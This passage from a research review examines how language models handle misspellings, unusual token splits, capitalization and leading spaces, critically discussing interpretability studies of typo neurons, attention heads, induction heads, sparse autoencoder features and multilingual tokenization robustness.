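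Part of the explanation is that a peak score doesn't show how early in the model words are recovered. Llama reaches its peak in layers where removing the words no longer affects its answers, so it recovers many of them too late to help. Early recovery is a better predictor of accuracy loss, at least within a model family. Larger Qwen and Gemma models recover more words early and lose less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion, while Gemma 2 loses 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. But larger models are better at most things, so this correlation doesn't show that early recovery causes the smaller losses.

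Qwen's low scores are harder to explain. The score misses words that a model stores in some other form, but Qwen's separate input and output embedding tables don't seem to be the cause, because the two smaller Qwen models use one table for both and recover fewer words early than the larger ones. Yang and colleagues also found that Mistral's limit on how far back attention can reach doesn't explain the differences between families.

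Mistral's result also shows that recovering words isn't enough to answer a question. The model then has to use them, which the recovery score doesn't measure.

### Scrambled words

Misspelled words would be hard to recover if many words turned into the same string. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, checked how often this can happen when inner letters are scrambled, as with "form" and "from". Of about 1.09 million distinct strings in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 (roughly 0.12%) share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another. When they hid such a word in an otherwise normal sentence, BERT picked the right candidate 96.6% of the time. However, BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, and models like Llama have only the preceding words when they process a misspelling.

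Context seems to matter less than this suggests. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled long single-token words in Wikipedia passages, for example turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". In three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the scrambled word's last token and the intact word's vector in the same layer. By the final layer, the similarity was close to 1 when they had scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but only about 0.5 when they had scrambled all of them. Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made hardly any difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words.

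A model can also work out a word from the text that follows it. A reader who is unsure about a garbled word at the start of a sentence usually understands it by the end, and a model could do the same at later positions. Wang and colleagues' measure would miss this because it uses only the vector at the word's last piece.

They also found that the last piece of a word attends more to the word's own pieces as scrambling increases. Some of this increase is automatic, because they add up the attention to all the pieces, and a scrambled word has more of them. More usefully, they found that heads 2 and 3 in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter model consistently attend to the pieces of scrambled words.

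### Typo neurons

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that deal with typos. They gave ten models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions each model could solve, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token, as in "a youneg swan". With one typo, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 still found the right word 86% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so 95% of the time.

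A typo changes how a word splits as well as how it is spelled. To separate the two effects, the researchers also prepared correctly spelled versions with the same number of tokens as the versions with typos. If "youneg" became "you" and "neg", they might split "young" into "y" and "oung". They then scored each neuron $n$ in the MLPs:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

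Each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on one version of the text. A high $\Delta_n$ means the neuron responds more to typos than to correct text, however that correct text is split. The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons by $\Delta_n$ "typo neurons".

Many typo neurons are in the first fifth of the layers in Gemma 2 and in the last fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. All three families also have many in the layers between, where Tsuji and colleagues think the models use the wider context to repair typos. In Gemma, the typo neurons 20–40% of the way through the layers were more active when the model answered correctly despite a typo. In the two larger Gemma models, the earliest layers had more typo neurons when the answer was wrong.

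The researchers tested whether the neurons matter by setting the neurons' outputs to zero, and did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for Llama and Qwen come from the appendix to the first version of the paper. With no neurons set to zero, all models score 100% on correct text because of how the researchers chose the definitions.

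| Model | Correct text, random neurons off | Correct text, typo neurons off | Typo, all neurons on | Typo, random neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 83 | 94 | 93 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99 | 84 | 92 | 91 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 85 |

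The typo neurons matter more than random ones, but not specifically for typos. In every Gemma and Llama model, switching them off did at least as much damage to correct text as to text with a typo, though three of the four Qwen 2.5 models lost more on text with typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help to process grammar and word structure in general. The comparison with random neurons may also overstate the typo neurons' importance. The researchers selected them for their strong response, so switching them off probably changes the model's internal state more than switching off typical neurons does.

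### Typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for attention heads in a similar way, by measuring how much each head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. When the input contained a typo, the heads that changed most mainly spread their attention more widely. The researchers switched off the 1.5% of heads with the largest change in either direction, which they called "typo heads".

| Model | Correct text, random heads off | Correct text, typo heads off | Typo, random heads off | Typo, typo heads off |
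|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87 | 81 | 80 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80 | 89 | 76 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 69 | 33 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97 | 46 | 88 | 41 |

In the two larger Gemma models, random attention heads were more important than typo heads, the few specialized heads that Tsuji and colleagues had expected to repair typos. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that typo heads matter less than other heads in larger models. In the published version, they conclude that many heads work together to repair typos in those models, while a few specific heads do so in the smallest model.

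The results don't really support either conclusion. Switching off 22 random heads in Gemma 2 27B cut its accuracy on correct text to 35%, so the intervention broke something much more basic than typo repair. Llama 3.1 8B could hardly do the task after losing either set of heads. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so an unlucky choice of random heads could have had a large effect.

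They acknowledge that their method cannot tell heads or neurons that repair typos from those that typos disrupt. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, the definition "not refined or processed" contained the typo "pbrocessed". One typo head, in layer 2, normally picks out sentence boundaries, and the typo disrupted it. Another, in layer 5, linked words with related meanings, which may have helped the model work out what "pbrocessed" meant. Both heads get large scores because both behave differently when there is a typo.

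The model may also solve the task without restoring the word. It could ignore "youneg" and still get from "swan" to "cygnet". Measuring accuracy cannot rule this out, and Tsuji and colleagues leave the question to later research.

### A head that merges pieces of words

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a small exploratory blog post that its author describes as a first project in the field, looks for attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B that help correct misspelled words. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model defined it as a computer. After the author switched off head 3 in the first layer, the model defined it as "to be a part of something". Switching off the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

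The author then tested every head on single words with their first two letters swapped, such as "ewather" for "weather", and measured the difference between the model's score for the correct word and its score for repeating the misspelled one. Only this head had a large effect on that difference. It seems to move information between the pieces of a word, so the author calls it a subword-merging head.

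It is less clear what the head copies. The author compared its output at "ather" with the output embeddings of all tokens, expecting the preceding piece, "ew", to match best. Instead, most of the top ten matches were words that start with the last letter of that piece, such as "weld", "ward" and "wallet". The signal seems to contain some information about spelling, but not the literal token. This resembles what Busigin and Pinter found in Llama-2-7B, where the heads that help to assemble split words push only weakly towards the right word.

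The study covers one small model, mostly one type of typo, and only words that the model could already correct. The author also warns that other heads may take over when one is missing, which would hide the heads' normal roles. Still, Wang and colleagues identified the same head 3 from attention patterns in the instruction-following version of the model, so two independent methods point to it.

### Do misspellings and unusual splits use the same machinery?

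Kaplan and colleagues repeated their test of randomly split words in Llama-2-7B with misspelled words. They made each typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. At the best layer, the vector at the last piece matched the original word for about 40% of misspelled words, half the rate for split words. The vector matched in at least one layer for 66% of misspelled words and 93.2% of split words. For both kinds of word, the match rate started to rise after the fourth layer and peaked at about the same depth.

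The similar timing suggests a shared process that works less well on misspellings. The subword-merging head fits this account, since a typo usually breaks a word into pieces that the model must combine. Yang and colleagues' finding that single letters and random splits have similar recovery curves also fits. But similar timing is weak evidence, since two different mechanisms could work in the same layers.

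The typo neurons suggest that models do some additional processing on misspelled words. These neurons were selected because they respond more to a misspelled word than to a correctly spelled one with the same number of pieces. A model probably needs this processing because the pieces of a misspelling, unlike those of a correctly spelled word, don't exactly match a word, so it has to find the nearest one. The neurons may find this match, or they may just react to an unfamiliar string.

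Models' internal activations indicate whether a prompt is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B, on questions with scrambled words, missing words and other damage. From the earliest layers, a linear probe could tell damaged from intact prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Models can therefore recover the meaning of a misspelled text and still retain information about the misspelling, much as they retain information about capitals.

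Another probe used the vector at the end of the prompt, after the first layer, to predict whether the model would get the answer wrong. It reached an average AUROC of 0.78. However, the researchers trained it on prompts with different amounts of damage, so it could do fairly well just by detecting how damaged a prompt was.

Garg and Beck also used activation patching to follow the repair through the layers. In the early layers, replacing the vectors at damaged words with those from the intact prompt affected the answer most. In later layers, replacing vectors at undamaged positions mattered more, and eventually the effect was concentrated at the last position. The early result is almost inevitable, since the two prompts initially differ only at the damaged words. The later shift fits Yang and colleagues' finding that words stop mattering at their own positions once the model has used them.

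Switching off the same components for split words and misspellings would better test whether the model uses them for both. In Llama-2-7B, for example, three heads in the second layer do most of the copying when the model assembles a split word. If switching them off harmed the recovery of "poro" as much as that of "po|or", misspellings would depend on the same first step. Any remaining difference would have to come from later steps, such as finding the nearest match.

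## How attention heads treat capitals and leading spaces

A model needs attention heads to recover a split or misspelled word, because the pieces are at different positions. It may not need them to match "pier" with "Pier" when each is a single token, since an MLP can give the two similar vectors without information from any other position. Attention heads matter once both forms occur in the same text. If a story has "Pier" in its title and "pier" two paragraphs later, a head may or may not link the two, and it may copy the word, its casing or both.

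### A head that suppresses related forms

The clearest example of a head that treats forms alike comes from GPT-2 Small, an old model with only 144 attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of them, head 7 in layer 10. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because they tend to repeat words from the context. Head 7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token, which makes "war" more likely. When everything else the head does was removed, this behavior reproduced 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

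They also calculated from the weights how the head changes the score of each possible next token $v$ when it attends to an earlier token $s$, which they call the source token:

$$\Delta_v = w_v^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, \tilde{e}_s$$

Here $w_v$ is the output embedding of $v$, the matrix $W_{OV}$ turns what the head reads into what it writes, and $\tilde{e}_s$ is the vector for $s$ after the first layer's MLP. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the source token itself is among the ten tokens the head suppresses most.

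On real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to it. In 42% of cases it was among the ten but another token came first. McDougall and colleagues found that this other token was a related form 90% of the time. They counted tokens as related if they differed in capitals, leading spaces or plurals, shared a root ("drive" and "driver"), or were pieces of the same word. For example, when the head attended to "VR", it most suppressed " VR" with a leading space. When it attended to "keley", the last piece of "Berkeley" without a leading space, it most suppressed " Berkeley".

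If these percentages describe the same cases, a related form came first about 38% of the time and the source token about 36%, so the head hardly favours the exact token over related forms.

The source token and the related form had an average cosine similarity of 0.520, which McDougall and colleagues think explains only part of the effect. The length of the vectors may explain some of the rest. Suppose the head writes a vector that points away from what all forms of the word share, $-k\,c_w$. The score of token $v$ then changes by

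$$\Delta_v = -k\,\lVert c_w \rVert\,\lVert w_v \rVert \cos(c_w, w_v)$$

The head can therefore suppress a related form with a long output embedding more than the source token, even if the related form's direction fits slightly less well. For example, if the cosine is 0.9 for the source token and 0.8 for the related form, the head suppresses the related form more when its embedding is at least 13% longer. The tokens the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of" and "the", whose output embeddings tend to be short, which fits this account.

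The 90% figure is weaker evidence about capitals than it looks, because it pools five kinds of relation and McDougall and colleagues don't report casing separately. Plurals alone could account for much of it.

Related forms may also affect where the head attends. The researchers recalculated its attention using only the part of the current vector that points towards each earlier token's own output embedding. This version reproduced just 25% of the head's effect. A second version, which used the directions of all related forms and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, reproduced 61%. Since the researchers made both changes at once, the related forms may not account for the whole gain. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the results still differed clearly from the real head's, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalized word. Many of these words were probably names,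 but a capital letter may also attract the head's attention directly.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, though they worked out the mechanism only in GPT-2 Small.

### Leading spaces

Heads can also link forms of a word that share no tokens. *Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)*, by coffeecat958433, gives an example from small models with a single attention layer. The name "Ralph" is one token with a leading space, but splits into "R" and "alph" without it. If " Ralph" occurred earlier and the latest token is "R", a copying head that attends to " Ralph" raises the probability of "alph".

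In a one-layer model, what a head adds to the score of "alph" depends only on the token it attends to, so training can store a link between " Ralph" and "alph" in the weights without a general rule about spaces. The model would have to learn a separate link for every name. Larger models could do better by building similar vectors for both forms of a name in their early layers.

The early layers also preserve the information that a leading space gives about a token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that respond to one particular word or piece of a word. Several nearly identical neurons often respond to the same string, such as "on". Some of these duplicates respond differently depending on whether the string is a whole word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one. A model needs this distinction because the "on" in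 "person" is unrelated to the preposition.

### Separate heads for meaning and exact tokens

To tell concept induction heads, which copy meanings, from token induction heads, which copy literal tokens, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They built prompts from random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then repeated the whole sequence up to the second "w". They took each head's output from just before that "w" and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. Then they measured how much the probability of "ax" rose:

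$$\text{concept score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\Big)$$

$C$ is the set of test words and $c_2$ is a word's second token. Since "ax" is two tokens ahead of the patched position, a head that makes it more likely has probably copied the whole word. To find heads that copy literal tokens, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

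High-scoring token induction heads and concept induction heads attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the early layers have assembled the whole word. Most concept heads are in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers.

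To find out which tasks depend on which heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that the model had to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, exact copies or the same words in another casing. They then disabled either the token heads or the concept heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

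| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | much worse |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Rewrite words in capitals or title case | little change | little change |

Llama-2-7b can still turn "pier" into "PIER" with either its main token heads or its main concept heads disabled. Llama-3-8b seems to use both types for capitals. Either type may provide enough information about the word, while another part of the model supplies the casing. However, the researchers never disabled both types together, so some of the model's other heads could also be responsible.

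Another experiment shows that the concept heads carry a word's meaning with little trace of its original form, at least when the forms differ by language. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word meaning "child". They copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into a run on another prompt, which asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. For some languages, copying the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning.

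The same experiment would work for casing. If concept heads from a prompt in capitals made the model write the new word in lower case whenever the second prompt asked for lower case, they would be carrying the word without its capitals. The split between the two types of head might be less clear for casing, because common casing variants are often single tokens. Disabling concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token words, for which a token and a word are nearly the same thing.

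In their follow-up on vector arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues used the weights of these heads to separate meaning from form inside a single vector. They added up the matrices with which the top 80 heads of one type transform what they read:

$$L = \sum_{(l,h)} O_{l,h} V_{l,h}$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ keeps mainly the information those heads would copy. Doing this with the concept heads' weights improved analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Feucht and colleagues report on the project's web page that using the token heads instead raised accuracy on spelling analogies from about 30% to about 80%. Only about 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were needed.

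Plurals show how the two kinds of information overlap. Arithmetic on plural nouns ("cow" and "cows") worked with either type of head, while arithmetic on verb forms ("search" and "searches") worked only with token heads. Making a noun plural changes its meaning, but the ending of "searches" only reflects its subject. Capitals may divide in a similar way, since the capital in "Polish" changes the word's meaning but one that only marks the start of a sentence does not.

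### Capitals attract attention

A word's casing can change how much attention it gets, even when its meaning stays the same. Dillitzer and colleagues tested this in 13 models, nine text-only and four that also process images. For each test question, they located the correct answer in the input text and changed the casing of the answer, of everything else, or of both. They then measured the share of final-layer attention that went to the answer's tokens, averaged over all heads, while the model processed the prompt.

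The table shows their results for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Only the casing of the correct answer changed, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Usual casing: accuracy | Attention | Capitals: accuracy | Attention | Alternating: accuracy | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72 | 4.3 | 81 | 5.4 | 58 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 3.4 | 84 | 4.4 | 44 | 5.3 |
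| Gemma-3-1B | 48 | 2.7 | 53 | 3.0 | 37 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 3.5 | 79 | 4.6 | 62 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 3.0 | 85 | 5.0 | 62 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 6.1 | 89 | 8.3 | 87 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 5.8 | 96 | 7.1 | 90 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 7 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.9 | 7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first seven models, which answer without reasoning beforehand, all attended more to the right answer when it was in capitals. Alternating case ("aNsWeR") attracted even more attention in all of them except Mistral. But alternating case also made all seven less accurate, by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B, so greater attention to the right answer clearly didn't help them choose it.

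Capitals raised accuracy, but the capitalized text was the correct answer, so the models may have picked the option that stood out. The study did not test this by capitalizing a single wrong option. Its results for SQuAD, a reading test without answer options, are consistent with this explanation. In Mistral-7B, capitals nearly tripled the attention to the answer, from 1.2% to 3.3%, but the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 21.2%. That share rose by no more than 1.7 percentage points in any of the seven models. Small differences on ARC also mean little. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/117, so the researchers apparently used 117 questions, and the changes for Qwen2.5-7B amount to one question each.

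Some of the extra attention may come from the number of tokens. "Running" is one token in Llama 3, and "RuNnInG" is five. The measure adds up the attention to all the answer's tokens, so splitting a word could raise the total even if no head responded to its casing. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this by comparing alternating-case answers in capitalized and lower-case surroundings. The attention shifts were similar, although the total number of tokens differed. But the answer has the same tokens in both conditions, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of splitting it.

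A better test used short sentences where changing the casing didn't change the token count. (The paper says the token IDs didn't change either, but that can't be right, because identical input would produce identical attention.) Attention to the word rose by 2.35 percentage points for alternating case and by 0.54 points for capitals. So casing affects attention even when the token count stays the same, though the effect is modest for capitals.

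The effect of capitals depends on contrast with the surrounding text. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which word it had focused on most. It named the word the researchers had chosen 12.6% of the time in normal text, 93.0% when only that word was in capitals, and 10.8% when the whole sentence was. A model's description of its own attention is weak evidence about its attention heads, but these answers show that it can tell which word has the unusual form.

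### Do reasoning models ignore capitals?

Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that alternating case has little effect on text models that reason before they answer. On average, it raised attention to the answer by only 0.23 percentage points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 in gpt-oss-20B. They suggest that reasoning filters out casing.

Their data don't support this explanation. They measured attention before the models had done any reasoning, so reasoning can't have reduced it. The shifts are small mainly because these models gave the answer so little attention to begin with. On ARC, the answer's share of attention rose from 0.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an increase of about two thirds, and by 70% in Qwen2.5-7B.

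The stable accuracy isn't informative either, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 7% and gpt-oss-20B about 1% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give roughly 25%. The test probably failed to record their real answers, perhaps because it cut off their reasoning. In the models that process images, unusual casing in the prompt drew attention away from the image, and this effect was larger in the reasoning models and largest in Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning makes a text model less sensitive to capitals.

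### How a merged word can still stand out

Heads can respond to a word's casing even if the model has merged its forms, because a vector can contain the shared word and its form side by side. Take the earlier description of a vector as a sum of a shared part $c_w$, a form part $s_f$ and a remainder $r_{w,f}$. Leaving out scaling, a head at a position with vector $q$ gives the word the attention score

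$$q^{\top} W\,(c_w + s_f + r_{w,f}) = q^{\top} W c_w + q^{\top} W s_f + q^{\top} W r_{w,f}$$

where $W$ is a matrix from the head's weights. If $q^{\top} W s_f$ is close to zero, the head attends to "pier" and "Pier" equally. If it is large, the head attends more to one form, whatever the word means. The same applies to what the head copies, which depends on a different matrix. So a head could attend to a word because of its capitals and then copy only its meaning.

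A small change in the attention score is enough to produce the shifts Dillitzer and colleagues measured. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so adding $\delta$ to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to all other tokens by $e^{\delta}$. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitals raised the answer's average share of attention from 6.1% to 8.3%. If one head matched this average and the number of tokens stayed the same, $\delta$ would be about 0.33.

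Individual heads can react much more strongly. In the same model, attention to answers in alternating case rose most in layer 24, where head 13 increased its share by 18.9 percentage points. Head 13 is the best candidate so far for a head that distinguishes casings, but Dillitzer and colleagues didn't disable it, so its role in the model's answers is unknown.

They also compared the internal vectors in layer 24 with those for normally cased text. The average cosine similarity was 0.496 when the answer was in capitals and 0.341 when it was in alternating case. They interpret the lower figure as a loss of meaning. The drop in accuracy makes that plausible, but the similarity alone can't show it, because a good representation of "aNsWeR" should also record its odd form. They give no baseline score for unrelated words, and it is unclear how they matched tokens when the two versions split differently.

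### Is there a head that merges casing?

No published experiment seems to identify an attention head whose main function is to give "pier" and "Pier" the same representation. The copy suppression head acts on related forms alike, but it is in the second-to-last layer and lowers the scores of words that earlier layers have predicted. Concept induction heads carry meanings, but Feucht and colleagues haven't tested whether the heads' output is the same for every casing. The head in Llama-3.2-1B that merges the pieces of misspelled words might also help when capitals split a word into several tokens, but nobody appears to have tested this.

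For single tokens, such a head may not exist because it would be unnecessary. McDougall and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Small, the first MLP in effect replaces the embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP, the model's average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044, a very slight improvement. Later layers therefore work mostly with the first MLP's version of each token, so this MLP would be a natural place to bring casings together. Comparing the similarity of "pier" and "Pier" before and after it would be a simple way to test this.

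MLPs also seem to handle the reverse step, from a word to its capitalized form. Merullo and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and found that they put words into upper case largely by adding a vector. Together with the single "capitalization" vector of Reif and colleagues, this suggests that a model can often change a word's casing by adding a vector, and that it needs attention heads mainly to determine which casing the context calls for.

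### Features that respond to every casing

Another way to look for merged words is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few standard directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each direction $d_k$ is called a feature, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the strengths $a_k$ are zero for any given input. If a model merges casings, it should have features that are active for a word in all its forms, and perhaps separate features for capitals.

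*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes autoencoders in which general features have more specific ones beneath them. One general feature responds most strongly to "pit" and "Pit", and a specific feature beneath it responds to "py", "python" and "Python". Another general feature responds to "script", and a specific feature beneath it responds to "Script". The second pair looks much like one feature for the shared word and another for its capital letter. But these are a handful of examples from a list in which several other features respond to mixtures of unrelated strings, so they show only that such features can occur.

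Other results suggest that individual tokens remain prominent deep inside a model. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in one autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 each respond to some single token on its own. In all the models and layers studied, the vectors at a position also stay very similar to those that single tokens produce on their own. Variants could still be merged, since a feature that "pier" activates might respond just as strongly to "Pier".

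Counting such features would require a measure of how mixed their casings are. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines one, along with a similar measure for leading spaces. For the $k$ tokens most closely associated with a feature, case consistency is the share that have the most common casing:

$$\text{case consistency} = \frac{\max_c\, n_c}{k}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of tokens with casing $c$, which can be lower, upper, title or mixed. A feature for all six common forms of "now" (three casings, each with and without a leading space) would score 2/6, and half of its tokens would start with a space. But six unrelated words in the same mixture of forms would get the same scores. To find merged words, researchers would also have to lowercase the tokens, strip the spaces and check that only one word is left.

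## Which variants models fail to merge, and which they merge too far

A model can fail to recognize that "n" + "ow" is the word "now", or it can make the opposite error and lose a difference in form that matters, such as the one between `user` and `User` in a program. If we write a vector as $c_w + s_f + r_{w,f}$, the shared part $c_w$ is missing or wrong in the first error. In the second, the other two parts have disappeared, or later layers don't use them. Researchers have mostly measured the first error, and mostly with unusual splits.

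### Unusual splits in English

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 standard tests. They split the text either randomly into pieces smaller than the default tokens or into single characters. The table shows the average percentage of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
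| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The paper's abstract gives only the figures for Qwen, the most robust of the three. The percentages also flatter the weaker models, because they count lucky guesses as performance the model kept. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single characters, so it kept 42% of its score. But guessing among four options would give about 25%. The share of its advantage over guessing that it kept was only

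$$\frac{32.4 - 25}{77.0 - 25} \approx 0.14$$

For Qwen, the same calculation gives 0.96. Yang and colleagues' tests with single letters also found very large differences between models of similar size.

Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. It fell slightly less when the models wrote a short answer than when they chose from a list. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write in normal tokens even after an oddly split prompt, so a longer answer gives them some normal text to work from.

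### Recognizing a word but continuing badly

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, did much worse at writing. Given prompts split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 wrote text in which at most 32% of the words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One base model answered a request for a recipe with the garbled but still relevant "I aam glade tio hear".

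Zheng and colleagues tested whether base models recognize oddly split words by asking the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat such words and correct any typos. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both then had to say which of two words was misspelled, when one was a real misspelling and the other a correct word with an unusual split. They were right 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So both versions usually recover the word but apparently mistake the split for a misspelling, which means they get $c_w$ right and $s_f$ wrong in the sum. A base model continues a text in the same style, so when it takes the split for a misspelling, it adds mistakes of its own.

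Further experiments with a small Llama model showed which part of instruction tuning fixes this. After normal tuning, 79% of the words the model wrote were common English words. The figure was only 7% when tuning left out the markers that separate the instruction from the answer, and 18% when the markers were kept but the text on both sides was one continuous passage. The model seems to need training to treat the prompt as someone else's text, whose style it doesn't have to copy. Jain and colleagues' view that later training plays a dominant role in robustness may therefore apply more to how models write than to how they recognize words.

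### Tasks where unusual splits help

On some tasks, Llama-3.1-8B did better with an unusual split. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Default split | Unusual split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose first letters form an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

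The first three tasks used single characters. For arithmetic, the researchers changed how digits are grouped. Llama's tokenizer starts from the left and splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Starting from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", so each group always stands for units, thousands or millions.

However, single characters lowered the same model's accuracy by 15.3 points on CUTE, a broader test of spelling and letter edits.

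### Other languages and scripts

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, by Ghosh and Jyothi, extends these tests to 27 languages and six sets of tasks. The average losses, as a percentage of the normal score, were as follows:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

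Llama lost about twice as much as Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, though the tasks differ. On translated ARC questions, performance in English stayed comparatively stable as the pieces became smaller. Qwen lost more than it did in English in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma did so in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque.

Ghosh and Jyothi also tested whether the models' internal vector for a sentence was closest to the vector for its translation. Unusual splits reduced accuracy most in Thai. European languages with plenty of training data had the highest scores but also large drops. Accuracy changed less in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, probably because their default tokens are already short.

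The researchers conclude that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to unusual splits. Part of their evidence is a regression on the ARC questions:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y + \beta_2 f$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a correct answer after re-splitting, $y$ is 1 if the model answered correctly with the default split and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the number of default tokens per word. In English, $\beta_2$ is −1.11, so one more token per word divides the odds of a correct answer by about 3. It is −0.97 in Chinese but only about −0.14 in Italian and Basque. This regression compares questions within a language, so it can't show that a language's tokens make it more sensitive than another language.

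The relationship reverses at the extreme. The researchers left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Gujarati, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Qwen's tokenizer can split a Gujarati sentence in about 13 ways, and Gemma's in about $10^{60}$. Splitting the text into single characters lowers Qwen's Gujarati score by 1.5 points and Gemma's by 10.4. Qwen looks robust here because its tokenizer has hardly any other way to split the text.

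Unusual splits also make a text longer, which could cause some of the damage. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5% of the default length. Scores on the ARC questions then fell by only 0.1 points in English and 0.2 in Chinese, but by 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. They write that the gap largely persists. However, the average loss over the 24 languages they list is about 2.8 points for splits up to 5% longer than the default, compared with about 6.5 for unrestricted random splits on Qwen3-8B, apparently the model in this test. The length-limited splits may do less harm because they change fewer tokens, so the role of length is still unclear.

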